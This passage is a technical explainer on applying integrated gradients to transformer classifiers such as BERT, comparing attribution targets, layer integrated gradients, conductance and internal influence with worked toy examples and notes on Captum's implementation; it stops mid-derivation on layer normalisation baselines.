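# Input tokens or hidden layers: choosing what integrated gradients attributes to in transformer classifiers

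## What can integrated gradients attribute a classifier's decision to?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains one output of a neural network on one input. It takes a single number, such as a sentiment classifier's score for the class "positive", and divides it into positive or negative shares among the values used to compute it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. In one text example, a network classified questions by the type of answer they call for. The words "how many" received large shares of the decision "numeric", which is sensible, but the name "charles" pushed the network towards "yes/no", which is an undesirable correlation.

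Those shares belonged to words because Sundararajan and his co-authors attributed the decision to the word vectors at the network's input. But a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and the GPT models, turns a text into vectors and then transforms them layer by layer, and IG can divide the decision among the vectors at any stage. The representation whose components receive the shares is called the *attribution target*. Changing the attribution target can change which words rank highest.

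### How a review becomes a score

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a transformer, on unlabelled text so that others could adapt it to tasks such as sentiment analysis by adding one output layer. Suppose a sentiment classifier built this way receives the review "slow but superb".

A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and adds two markers, [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end. If the vocabulary contains all three words, the review becomes five tokens. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several pieces, so "empower" becomes "em" and "##power" and takes up two positions. Each token is then an integer, its token id. A lookup table supplies a vector for each id, and the model adds two more vectors to it, one for the token's position and one for its segment, which matters when the input is a pair of texts. The sum is the input embedding, which has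 768 components per position in the smaller of the two BERT models.

Twelve layers with the same structure follow. Each begins with attention, which computes a weighted combination of information from all positions for every position. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) describes this as mixing context into the position's vector. A residual connection then adds back the vector that the position had before attention, and layer normalisation rescales the result. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately, followed by another residual connection and normalisation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, writes the output of both the attention and MLP steps as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)).

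A *hidden state* is the vector at one position after a given layer. Information moves between positions only through attention. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at "slow" can already depend on "superb" after the first layer.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier keeps one vector, the hidden state at [CLS]. The classification head multiplies it by a matrix with one row of weights per class to produce one number, called a logit, for each class. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Some implementations, such as AllenNLP's *bert_pooler*, pass the [CLS] vector through a layer with a non-linear tanh activation before the head.

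Other classifiers differ mainly in which final vectors reach the head. GPT-2 is a decoder, a model in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole review, so the GPT-2 classifier in vLLM, a library for running language models, classifies from the last token. A mean-pooled classifier averages the final hidden states of all positions. The documentation in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* lists last token, first token ("like BERT") and mean as settings of one option. This setting determines which positions can receive any score near the top of the network.

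### The integral

Let $F$ be a function that takes a vector $x$ with components $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns one number, and let $x'$ be a reference vector of the same size, the *baseline*. The IG score of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual values. At each point, the gradient is the rate at which $F$ changes when only component $i$ changes. The integral averages that rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the component's total change.

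Sundararajan and colleagues show why the gradient at the input is not enough, using a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so an attribution based only on that gradient would give $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. IG instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

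With two variables the more interesting business of sharing begins. Take $F = xy$ at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y$, which equals $\alpha$ along the path, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 1/2. By symmetry $y$ also gets 1/2. Together they account for the whole change in $F$, from 0 to 1. (The gradients at the input are 1 and 1, which would credit the two variables with twice what happened.)

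The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ whenever $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, a property called *completeness*. They therefore explain the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and gives an output close to zero. They use a black image for images and a zero vector in place of each word embedding for text, though they acknowledge that the zero vector does not correspond to any valid text. Padding or mask tokens are common alternatives, and the choice of baseline affects the scores.

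Practitioners approximate the integral for real networks by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points approximated the integral to within 5% in most of their applications, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system. Their formula applied to $xy$ with 20 points gives 0.525 for each variable, a total of 1.05 where it should be 1; with 300 points the total is 1.003. They recommend checking the sum of the attributions against the difference in output and adding points if the two disagree. The function documented in *Integrated Gradients*, from Meta's open-source attribution library Captum, uses 50 points by default and returns the discrepancy on request.

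Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided, because it holds for any reasonable path from baseline to input, and different paths can give different shares. For the function $xy$, if $x$ goes from 0 to 1 before $y$ does, the product stays at zero during the first leg and $y$ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable variables alike. They also claimed that path methods are the only ones with a certain set of desirable properties, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem in which more demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a network's output can go down as well as up. The paper repaired the claim by adding a condition, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations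 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of properties that each single out IG among a class of attribution methods. These theorems are of limited help in choosing an attribution target, because they concern how to divide credit among the variables of a given function, not which vectors in a transformer should be the variables.

### The places where one can cut

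Integrated gradients can attribute a classifier's decision to the vectors $h$ that the network computes from the text at any layer, because the rest of the network is a function of $h$ to which the formula applies. It cannot attribute the decision to token ids, which are integers, because one cannot take a gradient with respect to an index, as Captum's *FAQ* explains. The usual remedy is to start one step later, at the embeddings. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example with two sentiment classifiers, does this and obtains one value per word.

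For "slow but superb", with its five tokens, the candidates in a BERT classifier are these:

| Attribution target | Components | Does all information pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | 5 integers | Yes, but no gradient exists |
| Word embeddings alone | 5 × 768 | No, position and segment vectors enter beside them |
| Input embeddings (the sum) | 5 × 768 | Yes |
| Output of attention or of the MLP within a layer | 5 × 768 | No, the residual connection goes around it |
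| All hidden states after one of layers 1 to 11 | 5 × 768 | Yes |
| All hidden states after layer 12 | 5 × 768 | Yes, but only [CLS] goes on to the head |
| Final [CLS] vector | 768 | Yes, with no word positions left |

A *full cut* is a set of activations through which all information must pass. The input embeddings and the twelve layers give BERT thirteen full cuts with a vector at every position, so there are thirteen possible sets of scores for the same five tokens. These sets are alternatives, because information that passes through layer 3 also passes through layer 7, and adding the scores of both would count it twice. The layer version of IG in Captum's *Layer Attribution* accepts several layers in one call only if none of them feeds into another.

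Two ways to score a hidden layer are *layer IG*, which draws a straight line from the layer's baseline values to its actual values, and *conductance*, which keeps the straight line at the input and measures how much of the input's IG flows through each hidden unit.

### Three choices, and the word "target"

Besides the attribution target, anyone who applies IG to a classifier must make two other choices, and it is easy to mix them up.

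One is the *explained output*, the number to be divided. A classifier returns one number per class, but IG needs a single number, so Seldon, for example, takes the number for a given class, usually the true or predicted class. The user must also choose between that class's logit and its probability. Suppose both logits are 0 at the baseline, and the review raises "positive" to 3 and "negative" to 1. Scores for the positive logit then sum to 3, while scores for the positive probability sum to 0.38, since the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The ranking of tokens by score can also change, because a token that raises both logits by the same amount gets a positive score for the logit and a score of zero for the probability.

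The other choice is how to combine the scores for each vector into one score per token. IG scores every vector component separately, so each position has 768 scores. Captum's advice is to sum them, which preserves completeness. Other ways of combining them can change the ranking of the tokens, even when the attribution target and the explained output stay the same.

Captum's terminology makes the confusion worse. Its `target` argument selects the output to explain, which in a classifier is usually the class number, while the attribution target goes into a separate argument, `layer`. A call with `target=1` and the sixth layer as `layer` therefore attributes the output for class 1 to the hidden states at layer 6. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* also uses "target" inconsistently, for an output in one entry, a layer in another and a single hidden neuron in a third.

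### Why the results look alike

If the attribution target has a vector at each position, integrated gradients can produce one number per token, and the natural way to display these numbers is to colour some words of the text more strongly than others. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* shows how similar these displays look for different targets. The tutorial uses a BERT model that answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The question is "What is important to us?" and the correct answer ends with the word "kinds".

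For the start of the answer, the highest-scoring word embeddings belong to "it" (0.41), the comma (0.40) and "important" (0.35). The highest-scoring position embedding belongs to "##power" (0.50), which is not among the top five word embeddings. The tutorial also plots conductance for the same 26 tokens at all twelve layers. The attribution to the question word "what" rises steadily from layer one to layer nine and falls over the last three. One sentence is not enough to show how often or how far rankings diverge, but the explained output was the same throughout, so the differences come from the attribution target and its accompanying baseline and method.

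Scores from different stages measure different things. A word-embedding score is a share of the change in output when actual words replace padding tokens. A position-embedding score concerns word order, because the baseline puts every token at position zero. A score at layer nine concerns a vector that has already been through nine rounds of mixing across tokens. The tutorial puts all these scores into the same form by adding up the components at each position and dividing by the norm of the resulting list. After that division, the scores no longer sum to the change in output, and lists from different stages share a common scale whatever their original size. The undivided sums would not have helped much to distinguish full cuts, meaning stages that alone determine the output, because IG gives the same total at each of them when the baseline text is the same.

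The difference in meaning is clearest at the last layer of the sentiment classifier. Only the [CLS] vector goes on to the head, so changing any other final hidden state does not change the logit. The gradient with respect to those other states is zero, and layer IG after layer 12 gives [CLS] the entire score and "slow", "but" and "superb" nothing. In a decoder classifier the last token would get the entire score, and in a mean-pooled one all five positions could receive a share. The zeros in the BERT result do not mean that the words of the review had no influence on its classification. At layer 6, where every position still has some score, it is much easier to mistake the scores for the influence of the words themselves.

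## What changes when the integral is taken at a hidden layer?

A full cut divides a classifier into two functions. Lundstrom and colleagues write this as $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ turns the input embeddings $x$ into the hidden states $h$ of some layer, and $G$ turns them into the output being explained. If the cut comes after layer 6 of BERT, $H$ is the first six layers and $G$ is the other six plus the classification head. The baseline text $x'$ has hidden states $h' = H(x')$.

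An integral at the hidden layer can therefore run from $h'$ to $h$ without a new baseline. But the straight line between them is no longer the obvious path, because hidden states generally move along a curve when the input moves along a line.

### Two routes from the baseline to the text

Layer IG uses the straight line anyway. For a hidden unit $j$, meaning one component of the vector at one position, the score is

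$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_j = (h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h'+\alpha(h-h')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

This is ordinary IG applied to $G$. The lower half of the network affects the scores only by supplying the two endpoints.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived conductance from input IG by splitting the gradient with the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

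Each term of the sum is the part of the gradient that goes through one hidden unit. Putting a single term into the IG formula gives the flow from input component $i$ through hidden unit $j$,

$$C_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where both derivatives are those at the interpolated input $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Adding up $C_{ij}$ over all hidden units returns the input IG score of $i$. Adding it up over all inputs gives the total conductance of $j$. So input IG and conductance are the column sums and row sums of one grid of flows.

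Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs simplifies. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which input $i$ moves as $\alpha$ increases. Multiplying it by $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ and summing over $i$ therefore gives, again by the chain rule, the rate at which $h_j$ moves:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\bigr)\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

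Conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. Like layer IG, it multiplies gradients by steps, but it follows the curve that $H$ traces as the input is interpolated. The formula from Shrikumar and colleagues also made conductance require much less computation. Dhamdhere and his co-authors had needed extra gradient operators, and the added computation limited one of their experiments to 100 images. With the new formula, one runs the network on each interpolated input, takes the gradient at the layer, and multiplies it by the change in $h_j$ since the previous point.

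Internal influence leaves out the step and averages only the gradient along the same curve:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The formula above is a special case of a measure from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018), which averages the gradient over any chosen distribution of inputs, such as all images of cats. The formula averages it over points spread evenly between the baseline and the input.

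### When the two routes give the same scores

Suppose $H$ is affine, that is, $H(x) = Ax + b$ for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. Then

$$H(x'+\alpha(x-x')) = h' + \alpha(h-h') ,$$

so the hidden states do move in a straight line. The rate $dh_j/d\alpha$ is the constant $h_j - h'_j$, which comes out of the integral, and conductance becomes layer IG exactly. Adding position vectors to word vectors is an affine operation. A transformer layer is not affine, because attention weights depend on the vectors that they combine and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation. There is thus no reason to expect layer IG and conductance to agree from the first layer onwards.

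The two methods also agree when $G$, the part of the network above the cut, is a sum of separate functions, one for each hidden unit. Each unit then gets the change in its own function, whatever route the others take. The simplest case is a linear classification head. For a BERT logit computed directly from the final [CLS] vector, both methods give component $j$ the score $w_j(h_j-h'_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight in the head. If there is a tanh layer before the head, or if the explained output is the probability, the components interact and the scores can differ. The route affects only how credit for these interactions is divided among the hidden units.

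### The example "not good"

A small network that is all interaction makes the difference visible. Let $n = 1$ if the text contains "not" and $g = 1$ if it contains "good", with both at 0 in the baseline. There is one hidden unit at each position:

$$h_1 = n, \qquad h_2 = g(1-2n), \qquad F = h_1h_2 .$$

The unit at "good" takes the value 1 if "good" stands alone and $-1$ if "not" is also there, which is a crude form of mixing. The output for "not good" is $-1$ and the output at the baseline is 0, so a complete set of scores must sum to $-1$. (For "good" alone the output is 0, so this is a detector for the negated phrase and would make a poor sentiment classifier.)

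Input IG needs the output in terms of the words, $F = ng - 2n^2g$. On the straight line from the baseline, $n = g = \alpha$. The gradient with respect to $n$ is $g - 4ng$ and the gradient with respect to $g$ is $n - 2n^2$, so

$$\text{"not"}: \int_0^1(\alpha-4\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac56, \qquad \text{"good"}: \int_0^1(\alpha-2\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac16 .$$

For conductance, the same interpolation moves the hidden units along $h_1 = \alpha$ and $h_2 = \alpha - 2\alpha^2$. The second unit does not go straight to $-1$. It rises to 1/8 at $\alpha = 1/4$, is back at 0 halfway, and only then becomes negative. Since $F = h_1h_2$, the gradient with respect to each unit is the value of the other, and

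$$\mathrm{Cond}_1 = \int_0^1(\alpha-2\alpha^2)\cdot 1\,d\alpha = -\tfrac16, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_2 = \int_0^1\alpha\,(1-4\alpha)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac56 .$$

Layer IG replaces the curve with the line $h_1 = \alpha$, $h_2 = -\alpha$. Each unit then gets the integral of $-\alpha$, which is $-1/2$. Internal influence uses the original curve and averages only the gradients, which gives $-1/6$ for the first unit and $+1/2$ for the second.

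| Method | Score at "not" | Score at "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input IG | −5/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| Conductance | −1/6 | −5/6 | −1 |
| Layer IG | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Internal influence | −1/6 | +1/2 | +1/3 |

The network, the text, the baseline and the explained output are the same in all four rows. Input IG ranks "not" far above "good", conductance reverses the order, and layer IG has a tie. The grid of flows shows where the reversal comes from:

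| | From "not" | From "good" | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the unit at "not" | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Through the unit at "good" | −2/3 | −1/6 | −5/6 |
| Input IG | −5/6 | −1/6 | −1 |

The largest flow, $-2/3$, starts at the word "not" and passes through the hidden unit at "good". Input IG attributes it to "not", while conductance attributes it to the position of "good". The hidden scores alone don't show that most of the attribution at "good" comes from "not".

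Layer IG has no such grid, because it does not depend on how the hidden units moved between the endpoints. Its straight line can also contain hidden states that the network cannot produce. The midpoint here is $h_1 = 1/2$, $h_2 = -1/2$. But $h_1 = 1/2$ requires $n = 1/2$, and then $h_2 = g(1-1) = 0$ for every value of $g$, so no input leads to that midpoint. Conductance uses only hidden states that some input vector produces, but this is a limited advantage because the interpolated embeddings do not correspond to any text either. How the upper half of a trained transformer responds to either kind of state has to be tested empirically.

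### Internal influence and the argument over completeness

Internal influence gives the unit at "good" a positive score because raising $h_2$ would have raised the output, but $h_2$ fell from 0 to $-1$, and the output fell too. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same objection with a smaller network that computes $-x$ and passes the result on unchanged. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to $-1$. The only hidden unit has an internal influence of $+1$ but a conductance of $-1$. They report that internal influence also gives wrong signs in a real sentiment network, and that conductance agrees better with the effect of removing units from an image classifier.

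Shrikumar and colleagues raise a related problem with scale. Suppose we double a hidden unit's activation and halve all its outgoing weights. The network still computes the same function, but the unit's internal influence halves. Layer IG and conductance do not change, because the change in activation doubles while the gradient halves.

Layer IG and conductance have a further advantage for token scores. When the scores of all 768 components at a position are summed, each method's total is the same whatever coordinate system is used for that position's vector, because the total is built from dot products between a gradient and a step. Individual component scores do depend on the coordinates. The summed internal influence does too, so a token ranking based on it partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

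Leino and colleagues reject the demand for completeness. They distinguish attribution, the amount of an output that belongs to a unit, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to that unit, and see no reason why sensitivities should add up to a change in output. They note that only one of two established indices of voting power satisfies completeness, and that which index is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are. Because a network's behaviour is unpredictable outside the inputs of interest, they also want a measure to depend only on its behaviour on those inputs, which IG's axioms do not require.

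Their aim was to find units in image classifiers that matter for a whole class of images, and completeness adds little to that. Completeness matters more when the aim is to divide one decision among the tokens of one text, because a score of $+1/2$ at "good" for an output of $-1$ is then misleading even if the sensitivity is correct. The worry about unpredictable behaviour is harder to dismiss, and it is more serious for layer IG, whose path can leave the set of reachable hidden states.

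### Why the cut has to be full

For conductance, the proof of completeness takes one line. The sum over all units of gradient times rate of movement is the rate at which the output itself changes, so

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,G\bigl(H(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\bigr)\,d\alpha = G(h)-G(h') = F(x)-F(x') .$$

The same argument applies to the straight-line path of layer IG. In both cases, the last step requires $G(h')$ to be the output for the baseline text. This is true only if setting the layer to its baseline values removes all information about the actual text, which means the attribution target must be a full cut. All hidden states of one layer together form a full cut, but those at a few chosen positions do not. Neither does an attention or MLP output, because the residual connection bypasses it.

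Suppose a single residual step adds the attention output $a$ to the vector $r$ that bypassed it, and the explained output is $(a+r)^2$. Both $a$ and $r$ are 0 at the baseline, and the actual text gives $a = 1$ and $r = 2$, so the output rises from 0 to 9. If we attribute to $a$ alone and hold $r$ at its actual value, the output starts at $(0+2)^2 = 4$ and ends at 9, so $a$ gets a score of 5. This score measures the effect of adding the attention output when the rest of the text is already there.

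Conductance gives yet another number. If $a$ and $r$ rise together in proportion, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $6\alpha$, so $a$ gets 3 of the full change from 0 to 9 and $r$ gets the other 6. Looking at the attention output alone misses that 6. To account for the whole decision at this point in the network, one has to include the residual vector or attribute to the sum of the two vectors instead.

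### Attention weights and single neurons as targets

Some of the best-known uses of IG inside transformers attribute to only part of what a layer computes. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) scores attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other position. BERT's smaller version has twelve attention heads in each layer, each with its own matrix of weights. The method takes all the matrices $A$ of one layer, multiplies them by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 in 20 steps, and integrates the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. This gives a score for every pair of positions in every head.

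At the start of this path, no position attends to anything, and each keeps only what the residual connection carries past attention. The scores for one layer therefore sum to the intact model's output minus its output with that layer's attention switched off, rather than to the difference between its outputs for the text and a baseline text. The intermediate points are also artificial, because a position's attention weights normally sum to 1 but here sum to less than 1.

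The scores were still informative. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the attention weights involving [SEP] were large but had little attribution. When Hao and colleagues removed all but the 10% of heads with the highest scores, accuracy on this task was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they chose the heads by an estimate based on the gradient at the actual weights.

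Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, chose a smaller target. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the units that raise the probability of the right answer. Their candidates were the 3,072 intermediate units of each layer's MLP, at the masked position only. Their formula moves a single unit from 0 to its actual value $\bar w$ and integrates the gradient of the answer's probability $P$:

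$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w)-P(0) .$$

Dai and colleagues do not derive the second equality, but it follows from completeness for a function of one variable. As written, the score is the drop in probability when that unit is set to zero, which two runs of the model would give without an integral. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, which suggests that they computed the score differently in practice. Twelve layers have 36,864 such units, and 20 steps for each unit on nine prompts would take over 6.6 million gradient evaluations. The reported time is plausible if they scaled all the units of a layer together. In that case, the method is layer IG on a partial target with a zero baseline, and a unit's score is a share of a joint effect.

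"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept units that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for units chosen by activation alone. Integrated gradients can evidently locate components that matter even when most of the information bypasses the target, but the scores then can't show how much each part of the text contributed to the decision.

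### What Captum's layer method computes

In Captum's source code, the class `LayerIntegratedGradients` takes an input and a baseline for the whole model, runs the model on each, and records the values of the chosen layer, so the hidden baseline is $H(x')$. If the user gives no baseline, the code uses an all-zero model input. For a BERT model that takes token ids, this puts token 0 at every position, which is [PAD] in BERT's standard vocabulary. The hidden baseline is then what the layer computes for a sequence of [PAD] tokens, which is generally not a zero vector.

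The code then takes points along a straight line between the two recorded sets of values. At each point, it runs the model on the original text and overwrites the layer's output with the interpolated values. Using the original text as input doesn't affect the result if the layer is a full cut. But if the layer is an attention output, the residual connection still carries information from the original text, and the toy calculation above would give 5.

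The `attribute_to_layer_input` option overwrites a layer's input instead of its output. In a plain stack, the input of layer 7 is the output of layer 6, so the option only changes which layer one has to name. If the target is an attention module and the residual connection lies outside it, the option changes the copy of the hidden states that goes into attention but leaves the copy on the residual connection unchanged. The target then contains the same numbers as a full cut, but overwriting it does not replace everything that later layers receive.

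Captum's check on the result can help detect a partial target. It returns the difference between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$, which it computes by running the model on the text and on the baseline without overwriting anything. In the residual example, the scores sum to 5 but $F(x) - F(x')$ is 9. Adding more steps would leave this gap at 4, because it isn't numerical error. A large discrepancy that doesn't shrink with more steps may mean that the target is partial.

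Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` leaves out the factor $h_j - h'_j$. For "not good" this would give $-1/2$ and $+1/2$, which are average sensitivities like internal influence, but taken along the straight line from $h'$ to $h$. Captum computes conductance with `LayerConductance`, and `NeuronConductance` breaks down one hidden unit's conductance by input.

### Which axioms hold for hidden units

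Since layer IG is IG applied to $G$, it has all of IG's properties, with hidden units as the variables. Its scores are complete and linear in $G$, and a unit that doesn't affect $G$ gets a score of zero. Two units that can be swapped without changing $G$ get equal scores if they have equal actual values and equal baseline values.

Dhamdhere and colleagues show that conductance keeps completeness and linearity and still assigns zero to ignored units. However, it can lose symmetry. Let a single input $x$ feed two hidden units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and let the output $G$ be their product. Both units are 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$, and $G$ is symmetric in them. Layer IG gives each unit 1/2, while conductance gives $h_1$ 1/3 and $h_2$ 2/3, because $h_2$ changes mostly late in the path, when $h_1$ is already large. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025)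 observes more generally that replacing IG's straight path with another preserves its axioms except possibly symmetry.

However, that observation is too generous for paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that sensitivity can then fail even though completeness holds. Sensitivity requires that if only one variable differs from the baseline and the output changes, that variable gets a nonzero score. If the "not good" example stops halfway, at $n = g = 1/2$, the hidden values are $h_1 = 1/2$ and $h_2 = 0$, so only $h_1$ differs from its baseline value. Changing the upper half of the network to $G = 12h_1h_2 - h_1$ makes the output $-1/2$. Conductance then gives $h_1$ a score of 0 and $h_2$ the entire $-1/2$, although $h_2$ ended where it began. Layer IG gives the $-1/2$ to $h_1$.

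Paths that double back are also counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim for path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues based that claim on a theorem about monotone paths, on which no variable reverses direction, and averages over such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues found that a method using a non-monotone path also has the four required properties (completeness, linearity, a score of zero for ignored inputs, and the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function), yet can give a negative score for a function that never decreases. They added a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. Only monotone path methods and their averages satisfy this condition together with completeness, linearity and the zero score for ignored inputs.

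Conductance does not meet the added condition. In the halfway example with the original $G = h_1h_2$, every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1/2,0)$ keeps $h_2$ and the output at 0, so no score should be negative. But conductance gives $+1/24$ to $h_1$ and $-1/24$ to $h_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance may follow a non-monotone path, and they take this as a sign that such paths are useful, not as a flaw in conductance. Dhamdhere and his co-authors do not claim that conductance is unique and defend it as the natural way to decompose IG.

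Layer IG has stronger theorems behind it. Symmetry alone does not single out the straight line among monotone paths, since a path can be straight whenever two variables have equal values and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that scores stay the same when a variable's units change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This requirement suits hidden units particularly well because their scale has no inherent meaning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, correctly cautions that every such characterisation of IG fixes the class of methods in advance, but it goes too far in saying that each also fixes the path. Three of the four characterisations by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the straight line without assuming a path.

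Conductance does better than layer IG on another property. Leino and colleagues require that a hidden unit's score not depend on which other units are listed beside it, as long as the unit's value and its effect on the output stay the same. Suppose that in the "not good" network we keep $h_1$ but replace $h_2$ in the cut with the raw inputs $n$ and $g$, from which the upper half now computes $g(1-2n)$. The output responds to $h_1$ exactly as before, and the conductance of $h_1$ is still $-1/6$. But its layer IG score changes from $-1/2$ to $-1/6$, because layer IG integrates along a straight line in the space of the listed units, and replacing $h_2$ changes that path.

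The requirement that networks with the same function get the same scores needs the most care. It applies to input IG without further conditions, but at a hidden layer it can only apply to networks whose hidden units also match. Two classifiers can agree on every text and still have different hidden units. For example, a second network computes the same function $F = ng(1-2n)$ with $h_1 = n(1-2n)$ at "not" and $h_2 = g$ at "good", and mixes the positions only at the end. Input IG is unchanged, and layer IG is still $-1/2$ for each position. But conductance is now $-5/6$ at "not" and $-1/6$ at "good", which reverses its ranking in the first network.

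## Which version of the input embeddings should receive the scores?

Before layer 1, BERT adds the word embedding $w$, position vector $p$ and segment vector $s$ at each position and applies layer normalisation to the sum. Input IG could therefore attribute to the word embeddings, to the sum $e = w + p + s$, or to the normalised embeddings $\mathrm{LN}(e)$. Software often makes this choice implicitly. Captum's BERT tutorial and Seldon's example both use the model's embedding module as the attribution target, and that module returns $\mathrm{LN}(e)$.

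### The sum changes nothing, the normalisation does

Suppose the baseline replaces the words but keeps each position and segment vector. Then $e - e' = w - w'$, and the gradient with respect to $e$ equals the gradient with respect to $w$, because $e$ changes one for one with $w$. The two straight lines also pass through the same points. Every component therefore gets the same score whether the target is the word embeddings or the sum. The word embeddings are not a full cut, but this is harmless here because whatever bypasses them is identical in the text and the baseline. (Many recent models encode position inside attention and add no position vector at all, so the question does not arise.)

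Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(e)_i = \frac{e_i - \mathrm{mean}(e)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(e) + \varepsilon}} .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The division can bend a straight path, but the learned scale and shift that follow cannot, because they are affine. Dividing gives almost every vector the same length, about 27.7 for 768 components, so the normalised vectors lie on a sphere. As $e$ moves in a straight line from baseline to text, $\mathrm{LN}(e)$ generally moves along an arc on that sphere. IG on the normalised embeddings instead follows the straight chord between the endpoints. If the endpoints are at right angles, the middle of the chord has only 71% of the length that normalisation would give it.

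The token scores disagree only because the integration paths differ. Layer normalisation treats each position separately, so by the chain rule, adding up the conductance of the normalised embeddings at each position gives the same token score as IG on the summed embeddings.

### Scoring words, positions and segments separately

Captum's tutorial also shows how to split the sum. One call attributes to the word, segment and position embeddings as three targets, and it uses a different baseline from the call that attributes to the embedding module. The earlier call keeps every position and segment id at its actual value. The three-way call sets them all to 0 in the baseline, so that

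$$e - e' = (w-w') + (p-p') + (s-s') .$$

All three parts have the same gradient, so their scores at a position add up to the score their sum would get under that baseline. The word scores may still differ from those in a run that holds the position embeddings fixed, because the two runs compute gradients at different points.

For the end of the answer, "kinds" has the highest score in both the word list (0.49) and the position list (0.85). The tutorial divides each list by its own norm, so the higher position score does not mean that the position contributed more than the word itself.

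The segment scores need more caution because the tutorial's code prints the word scores beside the tokens with the highest segment scores, so only the order of those tokens is usable. That order looks right. [CLS] and the question's words have segment 0 in both the text and the baseline, so their segment scores must be zero, and none of them appears in either top-five list.

The tutorial's conductance heat maps describe a different computation from the one that produced the answer. The code feeds the output of the embedding module back into the model as `inputs_embeds`. In Hugging Face's BERT, this argument replaces only the word embeddings, so the model adds position and segment vectors a second time and normalises again. Passing in the word embeddings alone would avoid this.

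### Why a zero baseline fails before layer normalisation

Multiplying a vector by 0.1 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.1, so layer normalisation returns almost the same result as for the original vector. On a straight line from the zero vector to $e$, the normalised vector therefore changes almost entirely at the very start.

Take $x = (3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, and let the explained output be the first normalised coordinate. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1. At the interpolated point $\alpha x$ the variance is $\alpha^2$, so the output and its slope along the path are

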